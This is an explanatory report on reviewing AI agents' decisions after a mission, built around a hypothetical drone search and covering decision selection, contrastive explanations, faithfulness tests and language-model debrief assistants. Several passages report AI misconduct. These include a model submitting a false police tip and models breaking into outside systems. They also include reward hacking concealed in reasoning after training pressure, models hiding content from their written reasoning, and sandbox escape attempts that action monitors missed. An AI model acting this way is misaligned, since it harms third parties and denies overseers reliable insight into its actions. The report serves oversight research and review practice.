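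Reviewers can also look for decisions whose actual outcomes differed from the predicted ones, such as a flight that took eleven minutes when the planner predicted four. A single deer marked as a person with 0.55 confidence does not qualify, because errors are common at that confidence. Reviewers cannot find errors this way if nobody learned the outcome, as when a drone dismisses a heat source and never goes back to check it.

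A third approach is to look for differences between what the operator expected and what the AI did. The reviewers pause the replay just before a decision, ask the operator what the drone will do next, and compare the answer with the log. This can expose a faulty mental model even when the mission went well, for instance if the operator expected the drone to ignore a heat source but the drone correctly investigated it. The method takes too long to use for every decision, and it works poorly for decisions the operator already remembers.

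### Policy summaries

Researchers have also automated the choice. A policy summary is a short set of clips meant to show a person how an AI agent behaves. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects the moments at which the agent's choice mattered most by the agent's own estimates. Many agents trained by trial and reward assign a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) to each action *a* in a situation *s*: the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

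*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the agent, usually in simulation, and calculate *I*(*s*) at every step.
2. Keep a list of the most important situations so far, up to a fixed number such as five.
3. When a new situation is more important than the least important one on the list, replace that one.
4. Save a few seconds of play around each situation on the list, leaving a minimum interval between clips so that they don't all show the same incident.

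A list chosen this way can still contain five near-copies of the same scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one already on the list, and replaces that one if the new situation is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the method on agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man. People judged the agents' abilities more accurately from the selected clips than from baseline clips, such as randomly chosen ones, and they preferred the selected clips. Tobias Huber and colleagues (2021) also found that people understood agents better from important moments than from random ones, but that adding saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the agent, did not help in most cases. Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir (2022) found that showing people situations in which two agents would act differently helped them identify the better agent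 more than separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries did. After a software update, a drone team could similarly run the old and new versions on recorded situations and review those where the two versions act differently.

In these studies, people judged game-playing agents rather than reviewing a mission they had taken part in. HIGHLIGHTS would also place the decision the search team most wants to discuss, drone 2's turn towards the deer, near the bottom of its ranking, because the gap between the drone's options was only 0.04. The ranking depends on the AI's own values, so a decision ranks low if the AI wrongly scores two very different options as nearly equal. Reviewers can partly compensate by also listing the decisions with the smallest gaps.

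### Failures that nobody noticed

*Why did my AI Agent Lose?* adds visual tools to AAR/AI, the seven-step review for AI agents, so that people who know the task but not the technology can work out why an agent failed. Starting from a failure makes sense when the failure is obvious, but an AI can also act badly on a mission that ends well, or fail in a way that nobody connects with the mission.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes an automated test on 18 July 2026 in which the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the tip form, falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering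 personal data and making purchases, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The police did not know about it until the company told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam. The spam filter had limited the harm, but it had also kept the submission from the police, who were the most likely to complain. A reviewer who looked only at failed runs or complaints would have had no reason to examine this run.

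Anthropic found most of the cases in its report by searching transcripts, the written records of what its models did. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that this review began in July with cybersecurity tests, focused first on severe incidents, and later expanded to milder ones such as inappropriate form submissions. This order is reasonable, but it delays the review of milder problems.

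Even a very large search depends on how reviewers define what to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts earlier that year and found three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

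A random sample of the transcripts that a filter rejects can show what the filter misses. It can also help estimate how common a problem is, which a list of discovered cases cannot do. As Rijo points out, the October report does not give the number of incidents Anthropic found, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs that went wrong. Readers therefore cannot tell how often such actions happen.

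### Four decisions out of 240

In the hypothetical search mission, the three drones logged 240 decisions, and the reviewers have time to discuss four of them in the meeting. They write down their selection rules before watching the replay so that nobody can quietly leave out an embarrassing moment. They apply the four targeted rules first, then draw a random sample from the remaining decisions.

| Rule | Decisions found | Chosen for the meeting |
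|---|---|---|
| The operator overrode the drone | 7 | 41:01, drone 2 turns towards the heat source |
| The operator expected a different action | 8 | The same decision |
| Predicted and actual outcomes diverged | 9 | 23:40, drone 1 enters a ravine; the planner predicted 4 minutes and it took 11 |
| The options' scores differed most | 10 | 66:30, drone 3 climbs to avoid a power line |
| Random sample of the rest | 30 | 33:15, drone 1 dismisses a heat source as an animal |

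The four targeted rules produce 34 matches but select only 30 different decisions, because some decisions meet more than one rule. Drone 2's turn meets two rules and will be discussed first. That discussion will include the six minutes before the operator intervened.

Eight of the ten decisions with the widest score gaps are returns to base with a low battery. The reviewers skip these near-identical decisions, following the logic of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and choose the power line decision instead. The drone handled it well, and the operator needs to know what the drones do reliably as well as where they fail.

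Nobody had a particular reason to review the other 210 decisions. If 10 of them were errors, checking one at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding an error, while checking 30 would have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. At a minute each, one reviewer can check 30 decisions in half an hour. In this case, 29 look sound, but the recorded images for the other show that the "animal" drone 1 dismissed was a volunteer from the ground search party. The operator never saw the mistake because the drone raises no alert when it dismisses something. It did no harm that day, but it could have done serious harm if the person had been the hiker.

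One error in 30 suggests about seven among the 210, although with so small a sample the true number could easily be 2 or 25. Suppose the reviewers also judge that 12 of the 30 targeted decisions were poor. Someone who saw only those would think the drones chose badly 40 percent of the time. The estimate for the whole mission is much lower:

(12 + 7) / 240 ≈ 8 percent

Three of the four decisions on the agenda involve a possible error or a surprise, so the reviewers should give the team this estimate before the discussion starts.

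## Explaining why the AI acted as it did

The search team's review starts with drone 2's turn towards the deer, but "why did it turn?" has too many correct answers. The drone turned because it detected heat, and also because its developers placed a high value on possible sightings. Reviewers can narrow the question by naming an alternative, as in "why did drone 2 re-check the heat source instead of finishing its sector?" Researchers call the alternative the foil and the answer a contrastive explanation. With a different foil, such as sending drone 3 to look, the answer would be about how the drones divide the work.

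How reviewers can find out why an AI acted as it did depends on how it chooses its actions. A planner compares courses of action using an explicit description of the task, so reviewers can inspect the comparison. A learned policy turns inputs into actions using a large set of numbers learned in training, so reviewers have to probe it from outside. An agent built on a language model often writes out reasoning before it acts. Reviewers can read that reasoning, but it may not contain the real causes of the action. Many systems combine these methods. In drone 2, for example, a learned detector passes its confidence to a planner, which picks the route.

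### The comparison behind drone 2's turn

Suppose the planner multiplies 10 points for finding the hiker by the chance of a find, adds points for new ground covered, and subtracts points for flying. For the heat source, it uses the detector's confidence of 0.55 as that chance.

| Option | Possible find | Ground covered | Flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-check the heat source | 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
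| Stay in the sector | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 3.8 |

The drone's log rescales these totals to a range of 0 to 1, so they appear there as 0.62 and 0.58. The contrastive explanation is that re-checking scored 3.2 points higher for a possible find, which slightly outweighed scoring 2 points lower on ground covered and 1 point lower on flight.

The same figures yield a counterfactual, a statement of what the AI would have done had some condition been different. Re-checking ties with staying when

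10 × confidence − 1.5 = 3.8, so confidence = 0.53

The drone would therefore have stayed in its sector if the detector's confidence had been below 0.53 or the penalty for the flight had been more than 1.7 points. The operator can use the first counterfactual more easily because the confidence appears on the screen. They shouldn't treat 0.53 as a general rule, though, because the threshold would have been 0.68 for a heat source twice as far away, with a flight penalty of 3 points.

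The team can also use the table to work out what a change would do. If the developer raised the value of covering ground from 2.0 to 2.5 points, staying would score 4.3 and the drone would ignore this deer, but it would also ignore a hiker whose image produced a confidence of 0.55.

The table explains the route but not why the detector mistakenly gave a deer a score of 0.55. The planner received that score and did not check it. The table also doesn't show whether 10 points is the right value for a find, a judgement the developer made before the mission.

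### When the AI and the operator have different pictures of the task

A planner's calculations will satisfy an operator only if the operator accepts the facts behind them. The second decision on the agenda is drone 1's unexpectedly slow flight into a ravine. If the operator cannot see why any planner would choose that route, the planner may have been using a different map from the operator's.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as the removal of such differences. They start with two models of the task: the one the AI used and the one the person believes it used. A plan that is the cheapest in the first model may look wasteful in the second. A complete explanation is a set of changes to the person's model after which

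cost of the AI's plan = cost of the best available plan

with both costs calculated in the updated model. The most useful explanation is usually the smallest such set. A simple way to find it is to list every difference between the models, try each one alone, then try pairs, and stop when the AI's plan comes out best.

Suppose the planner's information about the ravine differed from the operator's in three ways. The planner's map showed open ground where the operator's showed trees, its wind forecast was an hour older, and its sector boundary lay 20 metres further east. If changing the trees to open ground on the operator's map is enough to make the ravine the best route, the explanation is "the planner's map showed the ravine as open ground", and the team can ignore the wind and the boundary.

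In this case the operator's map was right, and someone needs to update the drone's. Model reconciliation identifies the disagreement and changes the person's picture to match the AI's, which makes sense when a robot can see rubble that its commander cannot. In a review, the team also has to check which picture was correct.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue task. Twenty-seven people played a commander outside a damaged building. On each of 12 maps, which might be out of date, they saw a robot's route and judged whether it was the best one or only a workable one. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also give up 5 points for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful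 and easy to understand. The scoring weakens the result on correct judgements, because when people received a complete explanation, the correct answer was always that the route was the best one. A participant who simply believed the robot would also have done well.

In a companion study, 22 people explained the routes by marking up a teammate's faulty map. Most of those with no length limit listed every difference, while most of those asked to be brief produced the minimal kind of explanation. Some left out corrections that a teammate could infer from watching the robot succeed. For example, if a robot drives through a corridor, the rubble marked on the map must be gone. Explanations in a post-task review can often be shorter because everyone has seen which actions worked.

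When a meeting covers several decisions, a minimal correction that justifies the second plan can make the first look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the team discusses next, but they did not test it.

An AI can also avoid the need to explain by doing what people expect. In the same study, the robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 but needed an average of 2.5 map corrections to explain. Routes that looked best on the commander's outdated map had an average cost of 16. Before a team orders its drones never to surprise anyone, it should estimate how much worse their routes would be.

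Some planners learn their own model of the world and search through possible futures. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues point out in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that such an agent's search tree contains the whole basis of each decision. The tree is far too large to read, so their display showed only part of it at a time. They gave the display to 11 students assessing an agent that played a strategy game. Another 11 used the same display for an agent that did not look ahead and so had no tree. The first group made 48 comments about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the second made 20. The researchers did not score the comments' accuracy, so the result shows that people used the explanation more when it included a search tree, but not that they understood the agent better.

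### Probing a learned policy

Drone 2's detector has no table of points to inspect. Reviewers can still find out which parts of the image mattered by changing them and running the detector again. A saliency map displays the results, usually with brighter colours where a change had more effect:

importance of a region = output for the original image − output for the altered image

Suppose that blanking out the deer's raised head and neck lowers the detector's confidence from 0.55 to 0.20, while blanking out its legs lowers it only to 0.54. The saliency map then supports the conclusion that the detector was responding mainly to the head and neck, but it doesn't show why. The reviewers might guess that the head and neck formed an upright warm shape like a standing person, but they would have to test that guess on other upright warm shapes.

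Reward decomposition shows what the AI expected to gain. It splits up *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected future reward that HIGHLIGHTS uses to rank moments. The developers divide the reward into types and train the agent to predict each one separately:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*)

The agent still picks the action with the highest total, but reviewers can see the parts of that total as a row of bars, like the columns in drone 2's table. Developers have to build the agent this way from the start, so a team that wants these bars after a mission needs to ask for them when it buys the system.

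In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) at Oregon State University compared saliency maps with reward bars. They recruited 124 people with no training in AI to study an agent that controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four targets the tank would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing six types of reward, and one saw both maps and bars. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

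The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (*p* = 0.005). Across all four groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (*p* = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was less certain (*p* = 0.086). The two methods also helped people notice different things. The eight participants who noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was attacking enemies, had all seen reward bars. The agent learned this error in training, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random to explore. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

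Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately and the group with none predicted most accurately. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything on the screen. Their group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, although everyone had at least eight minutes per decision. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. This is a reason for the search team to start its discussion of drone 2 with the reward table and show the saliency map only if someone asks about the deer.

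Neither method shows how one event leads to another. Prashan Madumal and colleagues (2020) used a causal model to address this. The model is a diagram whose arrows run from each action, through the things it changes, to the agent's goals. To explain why an agent built one thing instead of another, their program follows the arrows from both actions and reports where they lead. In a study of 120 people watching an agent play StarCraft II, these explanations helped people predict the agent's actions better than two simpler kinds did. A causal model of drone 2 might run from "leave sector" to "less ground covered" to "lower chance of finding the hiker there". But somebody has to draw the arrows, and explanations based on the diagram can't mention the battery if it lacks an arrow from battery level to route choice.

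In counterfactual replay, the reviewers restore the recorded state just before the decision, change one thing, and run the policy again, all without needing a diagram. If the policy chooses partly at random, they repeat the run many times and count how often each action occurs. Replay is reliable for a single decision if the team recorded everything an exact replay requires, but it is much less reliable when reviewers let the altered mission continue. For example, replay could show that drone 2 would have stayed in its sector at a confidence of 0.50, but the team would need to know where the hiker was walking to claim that the drone would then have found the hiker by minute 60.

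In a team with three drones, one drone may act as it does because of what another is doing. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes explanations that include how agents' tasks depend on one another. In its user study, people correctly answered significantly more questions about the agents' behaviour with these explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately.

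### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Any of these methods can produce an explanation that convinces the team but is wrong. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for language models similarly, as the degree to which the stated reasoning is causally responsible for the output. This definition suggests testing an explanation by changing the cause it cites, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the action changes.

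Suppose two explanations of drone 2's turn are on the table. One is that its confidence was above 0.53. The other is that it had nearly finished its sector and had little left to do there. The reviewers rerun the decision four times:

| Change to the recorded inputs | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence lowered to 0.52 | Stays, if the first explanation is right | Stays |
| Confidence lowered to 0.54 | Still turns, if the first explanation is right | Turns |
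| Sector 50 percent searched instead of 70 | Stays, if the second explanation is right | Turns |
| Sector 20 percent searched instead of 70 | Stays, if the second explanation is right | Turns |

The first explanation passes and the second fails. The run at 0.54 matters as much as the one at 0.52 because it shows that the first explanation's threshold is in the right place. An explanation that predicts what the AI will do in new conditions deserves more confidence than one that only fits the original event.

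The test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If the drone would have turned either for the heat or for a radio message reporting a sighting nearby, removing the heat alone would change nothing, and the reviewers might wrongly rule it out. They should then remove both together. Unnatural changes can also mislead. A deer with a black rectangle over its head is unlike anything in the detector's training images, so the detector may be reacting to the rectangle rather than to the missing head.

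Saliency maps have done poorly in such tests. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) scrambled the learned parameters of image-recognition networks. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have shown what the networks had learned. Akanksha Atrey and colleagues (2020) altered games to test explanations that people had drawn from saliency maps of agents playing them. The results often did not support the explanations. Saliency maps are a good source of ideas to test by replay, but they are not enough evidence for a final report on their own.

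### Written reasoning and tool-call records

Suppose the team also uses a language-model agent to assign sectors to the drones. The agent leaves two kinds of evidence. Its tool-call record contains each request it sent to other software, such as a weather service or the drones' planner, and each response. Its written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is the text it produced before acting.

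The tool-call record is firmer evidence than the agent's written reasoning. If the agent assigned drone 2 to a windy ridge, the record can show whether it requested a wind forecast and whether the request failed. The written reasoning helps explain what the agent did with the forecast, which the record can't show. OpenAI found that monitors reading only a model's actions and outputs detected far less misbehaviour than monitors reading its chain of thought. But *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that the reasons an agent gives for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine what it did.

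Researchers often test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20 percent of cases, according to *Mind the GAP* (2026). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of such results, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Omissions matter to a reviewer either way, because if a volunteer's stray remark changed the agent's plan and the reasoning omits it, the team will look for the cause in the wrong place.

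*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts, not only trick questions, although models trained to reason at length did better than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that results depend on the task as well as the model. A good score on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how faithful an agent's reasoning will be when it assigns search sectors.

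Other experiments show that written reasoning can strongly affect what an agent does. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small language models to archive files without touching locked ones, which the agents had to identify from a history of events. With reasoning, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, broke the rule in about 2 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 23 percent without reasoning.

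The researchers then prepared 114 pairs of histories that were identical except for whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 of the 114 cases with reasoning written for the unlocked version, even though the history showed that the file was locked. In a harder version of the test, where the lock changed partway through, Qwen3-8B's actions still followed the swapped reasoning, but the second model's hardly did at all.

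An AI's correct answer to a question after a mission is not evidence that it used that information when it acted. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, nearly all its violations on the files it was meant to archive involved files whose locked status had been stated and had not changed since. Yet when asked whether such a file was locked, the model almost always answered correctly. It also drew on different parts of the input when answering than when acting. Similarly, an agent that correctly answers "was there a wind warning for the ridge?" may still have assigned the drone without using the warning. Teams face the same problem when they put such questions to a debrief assistant, a language-model tool that answers from the mission's records.

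An agent's conclusion can also fail to follow from its premises. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested whether poker agents' decisions followed from their reasoning and, separately, whether their actions matched their decisions. When the agents had to write their decision in a labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5's actions contradicted it only 0.7 percent of the time. When Wang's software extracted the decision from free text instead, the apparent rate rose to 26 percent, largely because the text mentioned several options and the software picked the wrong one. A search team can avoid such errors by having its agent log each decision in a fixed field.

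The first step was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42 percent, when it needed only about 17 percent to justify staying in. It restated a rule requiring a raise but then only called, describing its hand as marginal. Misapplied rules made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify, and nearly all of these errors were too cautious. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut their frequency in half. A reviewer who checked only that the action matched the stated decision would have missed all of them. For the agent that assigns sectors, the team should therefore check whether the facts in the reasoning match the inputs, whether the decision follows from those facts, and whether the action carried out the decision.

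### How training and newer models affect written reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its results. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Anyone judging the first model by its reasoning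 alone would have concluded that it was cheating less.

A team that buys an agent should ask the supplier whether training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes readable reasoning as a useful but possibly fragile way to oversee AI, and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. Two of their findings, as described in the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), matter for a review.

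The first is that models can do more without writing anything down. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the Institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A decision as simple as drone 2's would be well within Astra's limit, so an agent could make it with little or no written trace.

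Second, recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. OpenAI had earlier found that models were surprisingly bad at this kind of control, and had taken that as good news for monitoring. Even recent models struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The Institute tested only models that had received explicit instructions, so it did not measure how often models omit things in ordinary use.

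Tool-call records also have limits, because even a full list of actions can be hard to interpret. In the weakest of the Institute's simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to restrict what a model can do), a monitor that saw only actions missed 45 percent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The Institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. These tests differ from operational work, where a team is unlikely to face an AI that is trying to escape.

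Taken together, the studies from 2025 and 2026 support treating an AI's written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence of why it acted. The reasoning often reflects real causes, especially when the task is too hard to do without writing, and it can point reviewers to facts they would never have thought to check. Before acting on a stated reason, the team should rerun the task with the cited fact changed to see whether the AI's action changes.

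### The case for policies people can read

Explanations would not need this testing if people could read the policy directly. The best-known argument for using readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Users can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also argued that simple models often perform just as well when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of previous offences. People can read the decision tree that controls the agent in Gu and colleagues' Minecraft testbed, so they don't need to test whether the logged branch is a faithful explanation.

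The usual reply is that many operational inputs are not meaningful quantities. Drone 2's detector receives hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and no short list of rules reliably separates deer from people in a thermal image. A readable detector would probably miss more hikers. A simple type of model doesn't guarantee a readable policy, either. Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2018) trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that played the video game Pong. The tree played perfectly, but it had hundreds of nodes, more than most reviewers could keep in mind during a meeting.

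Some researchers have tried to build agents that perform well and can explain their goals by training a policy in layers. A high-level part picks a goal that people can understand, and lower-level parts carry it out. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a test of such an agent with human partners. The agent performed well and could announce its actual goals as explanations, but the benefits to its partners were less clear. They seemed to learn faster, but it remained uncertain whether this would lead to lasting gains in performance, and spoken explanations appeared to weaken their bond with the agent. The paper suggests that one cause was a gap between the intentions the agent announced and the behaviour people saw. Even a true announcement can confuse a partner if the agent drops the goal a second later.

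Drone 2 is already a compromise of this kind, because anyone can check its planner by hand but nobody can check its detector that way. This suits a search team reasonably well, since the most contestable choices, such as how to weigh a possible find against an unfinished sector, are in the planner. The team can debate those choices in the meeting and ask the developer to change them. For the detector, the team has to rely on altered images, reruns and a growing collection of cases where the drones mistook animals for people.

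## Using a language model to answer questions about the mission

An engineer can explain drone 2's turn with a table of scores and a few reruns. But the operator may have thirty more questions, and few teams can keep an engineer in the room to look up the answers. A debrief assistant could look up some of them.

The US Air Force wants a language model to answer questions about missions flown by its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that AI software flies alongside crewed fighters. In demonstrations, engineers have gone through code and results to find out what the software did. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force set up in June 2025 to learn how to use the aircraft. He said pilots could not debrief this way: "We can't have the dude in the corner searching through the code." Aspen Pflughoeft reported in *Aerospace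 America* that Jensen wants to ask a language model what the software did at a certain time and place, and why. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* (2026), the unit wants pilots to debrief with the software as they do with each other.

Pilots also want to save time. In the Mitchell Institute's *CCA and Pilots*, a podcast recorded before the prototypes first flew, the former F-15 pilot Ray O'Mara describes training days of more than 12 hours, when crews are too tired to learn much by the time they have reconstructed the flight and reached the important lessons. Mike Benitez of Shield AI, which makes software for these aircraft, expected that a support representative would at first sit in the debrief and look up answers to pilots' questions, such as whether the aircraft had detected something.

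The podcast's host, Heather Penney, worried that pilots who receive a finished reconstruction would get less practice at working out what happened, a skill they also need in the air. O'Mara replied that evidence should settle the matter. Until it does, a team can have people reconstruct an event themselves before consulting the tool.

### ARCADE and the tools around it

In early July 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave Jensen's unit a prototype debrief assistant called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine). It came from a research programme that Hosea Siu and Rohan Paleja led after a Reaper drone unit told them how much debriefs mattered to its teamwork. The same programme produced the After-Action Explanation tool, which Gu and colleagues built on their Minecraft event log.

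The Minecraft tool plays two videos side by side, one from the person's viewpoint and one from the AI agent's, on a timeline that marks the agent's decision points. A chat window next to the videos connects to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. With each question, the tool sends GPT-4 the conversation so far, the event log and a context document that describes the mission, the participants' abilities and how the agent makes decisions. It also sends the time at which the user has paused the video, so the user can ask "why is it doing that?" without saying when. GPT-4 doesn't receive the video, so if the agent walks into a wall and the log has no entry for it, the model has no information about the collision the user can see.

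Gu and colleagues had planned but not yet run a user study in which people would play three rounds with the agent. Some would use the tool after each round and others would not. The researchers could introduce random faults into the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people worked out what was wrong. This would be a good test because the researchers would know the true cause of each fault.

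ARCADE uses pre-mission information as well as flight data. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, says pilots should be able to question the data "as if the pilot of the CCA" were in the room. They could find the answers in the raw data themselves, he says, but a debrief may involve dozens of questions. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, warns that hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and bias affect ARCADE as they do public language models. Commercial models also lack fighter pilots' vocabulary. Heier says the team has made advances on these problems, but the Laboratory's account does not describe them or give any results from the user testing, so there is no public evidence yet that either tool improves a debrief.

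Other organisations are introducing similar products. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps wargaming contest scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Players can discuss their games with a language model that uses the game data to identify their strengths and weaknesses. Because players compete against an AI, the reviews will focus more on their decisions than on cooperation with a teammate.

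Thales launched its Gladiator analytics platform in June. According to Halldale's *AI Platform Speeds Up Military Training Debriefs* (2026), it combines data from soldiers, vehicles and drones, transcribes noisy radio traffic, and delivers results within minutes without an internet connection. Saab first showed its Automated After-Action Review at a trade fair in December. Saab says it will support human evaluators rather than replace them, and Halldale's *AI Turns Exercise Data Into After-Action Insights* (2026) reports that armed forces are already testing it. These are the makers' claims, and neither announcement includes accuracy figures. Both companies describe tools for reviewing military exercises in general, so a buyer would need to ask whether either product can answer questions about an AI teammate's decisions.

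### How an assistant produces an answer

Suppose the search team asks, "How long did the operator take to send drone 2 back?" A well-built assistant would answer in five steps.

1. *Ingest the records.* Before anyone asks a question, software puts the logs, transcripts and mission plan into one format, corrects the timestamps and numbers every entry. It may also translate sensor data into text. *ROS Help Desk* (2025), for instance, describes a tool for robots that processes camera and laser data so that a language model can connect a sensor fault with a system failure.
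2. *Retrieve the relevant entries.* The assistant searches for entries about drone 2 and the operator around minute 41. It finds the heat alert at 40:53, the turn at 41:01, the boundary crossing at 41:40 and the order to return at 47:05.
3. *Compute with a tool.* The model passes the times to a small program that subtracts them. A model that does the sum itself might treat the times as decimals and get 47.05 − 41.40 = 5.65 minutes, when the correct interval is 5 minutes 25 seconds.
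4. *Write the answer.* The operator took 6 minutes 12 seconds from the alert, 6 minutes 4 seconds from the turn, or 5 minutes 25 seconds from the boundary crossing. The answer has to name the starting point, because a bare "about six minutes" would hide the choice.
5. *Cite the entries.* The assistant attaches the entry numbers so that anyone can open them and check.

Researchers use the term "retrieval-augmented generation" for this combination of retrieval and writing. The Minecraft tool skips retrieval and sends the whole log, which is practical for a 15-minute game. But the three drones' event logs would be about 6 megabytes of text, more than many models can take in at once. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) warns that retrieval may return material that looks similar but isn't relevant. For a question about the deer, the search could return drone 1's dismissal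 of a heat source at 33:15, and the model could merge the two events.

Citations don't prevent this, because a model can cite a real log entry that doesn't support its claim. Software can check for such mismatches. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a program that compares each of an AI agent's stored memories of a conversation with the passage it came from. If the passage doesn't support a memory, the program splits the memory into single facts, checks each one, and has a language model correct or discard those that fail. A debrief assistant could check its claims against log entries in the same way.

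*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) leaves even less to the language model. In the laboratory task, a person and a robot inspected the cases of computer drives together. Software compared runs of the task by cost, duration and number of tasks, and used logical rules to infer, for example, that one run was more expensive than another. It also labelled a run atypical if any of the three values lay outside the range in which most runs fell. The language model only put these conclusions into words. Its explanations were shorter and easier to read than those the rules produced alone.

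The researchers used an automatic similarity score to measure whether the meaning survived, but that score can stay high even if the model drops the word "not". The method also can't answer questions that its rules don't cover. That may be acceptable to a search team for routine facts, such as which drone flew furthest, but the rules won't cover the unexpected questions that a review tends to raise.

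### Whether the assistant is the agent

Groll's phrase about the pilot being in the room could mislead a team about where the answers come from. ARCADE analyses the aircraft's data but is separate from the software that flew the aircraft, as Benitez's support representative would be. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) shows how easily a tool can hide this difference. Its prompt gives a language model descriptions of a robot's last five minutes of activity and tells the model to answer "as if you were the robot", so the user reads "I stopped because..." even though the model had no part in the decision to stop.

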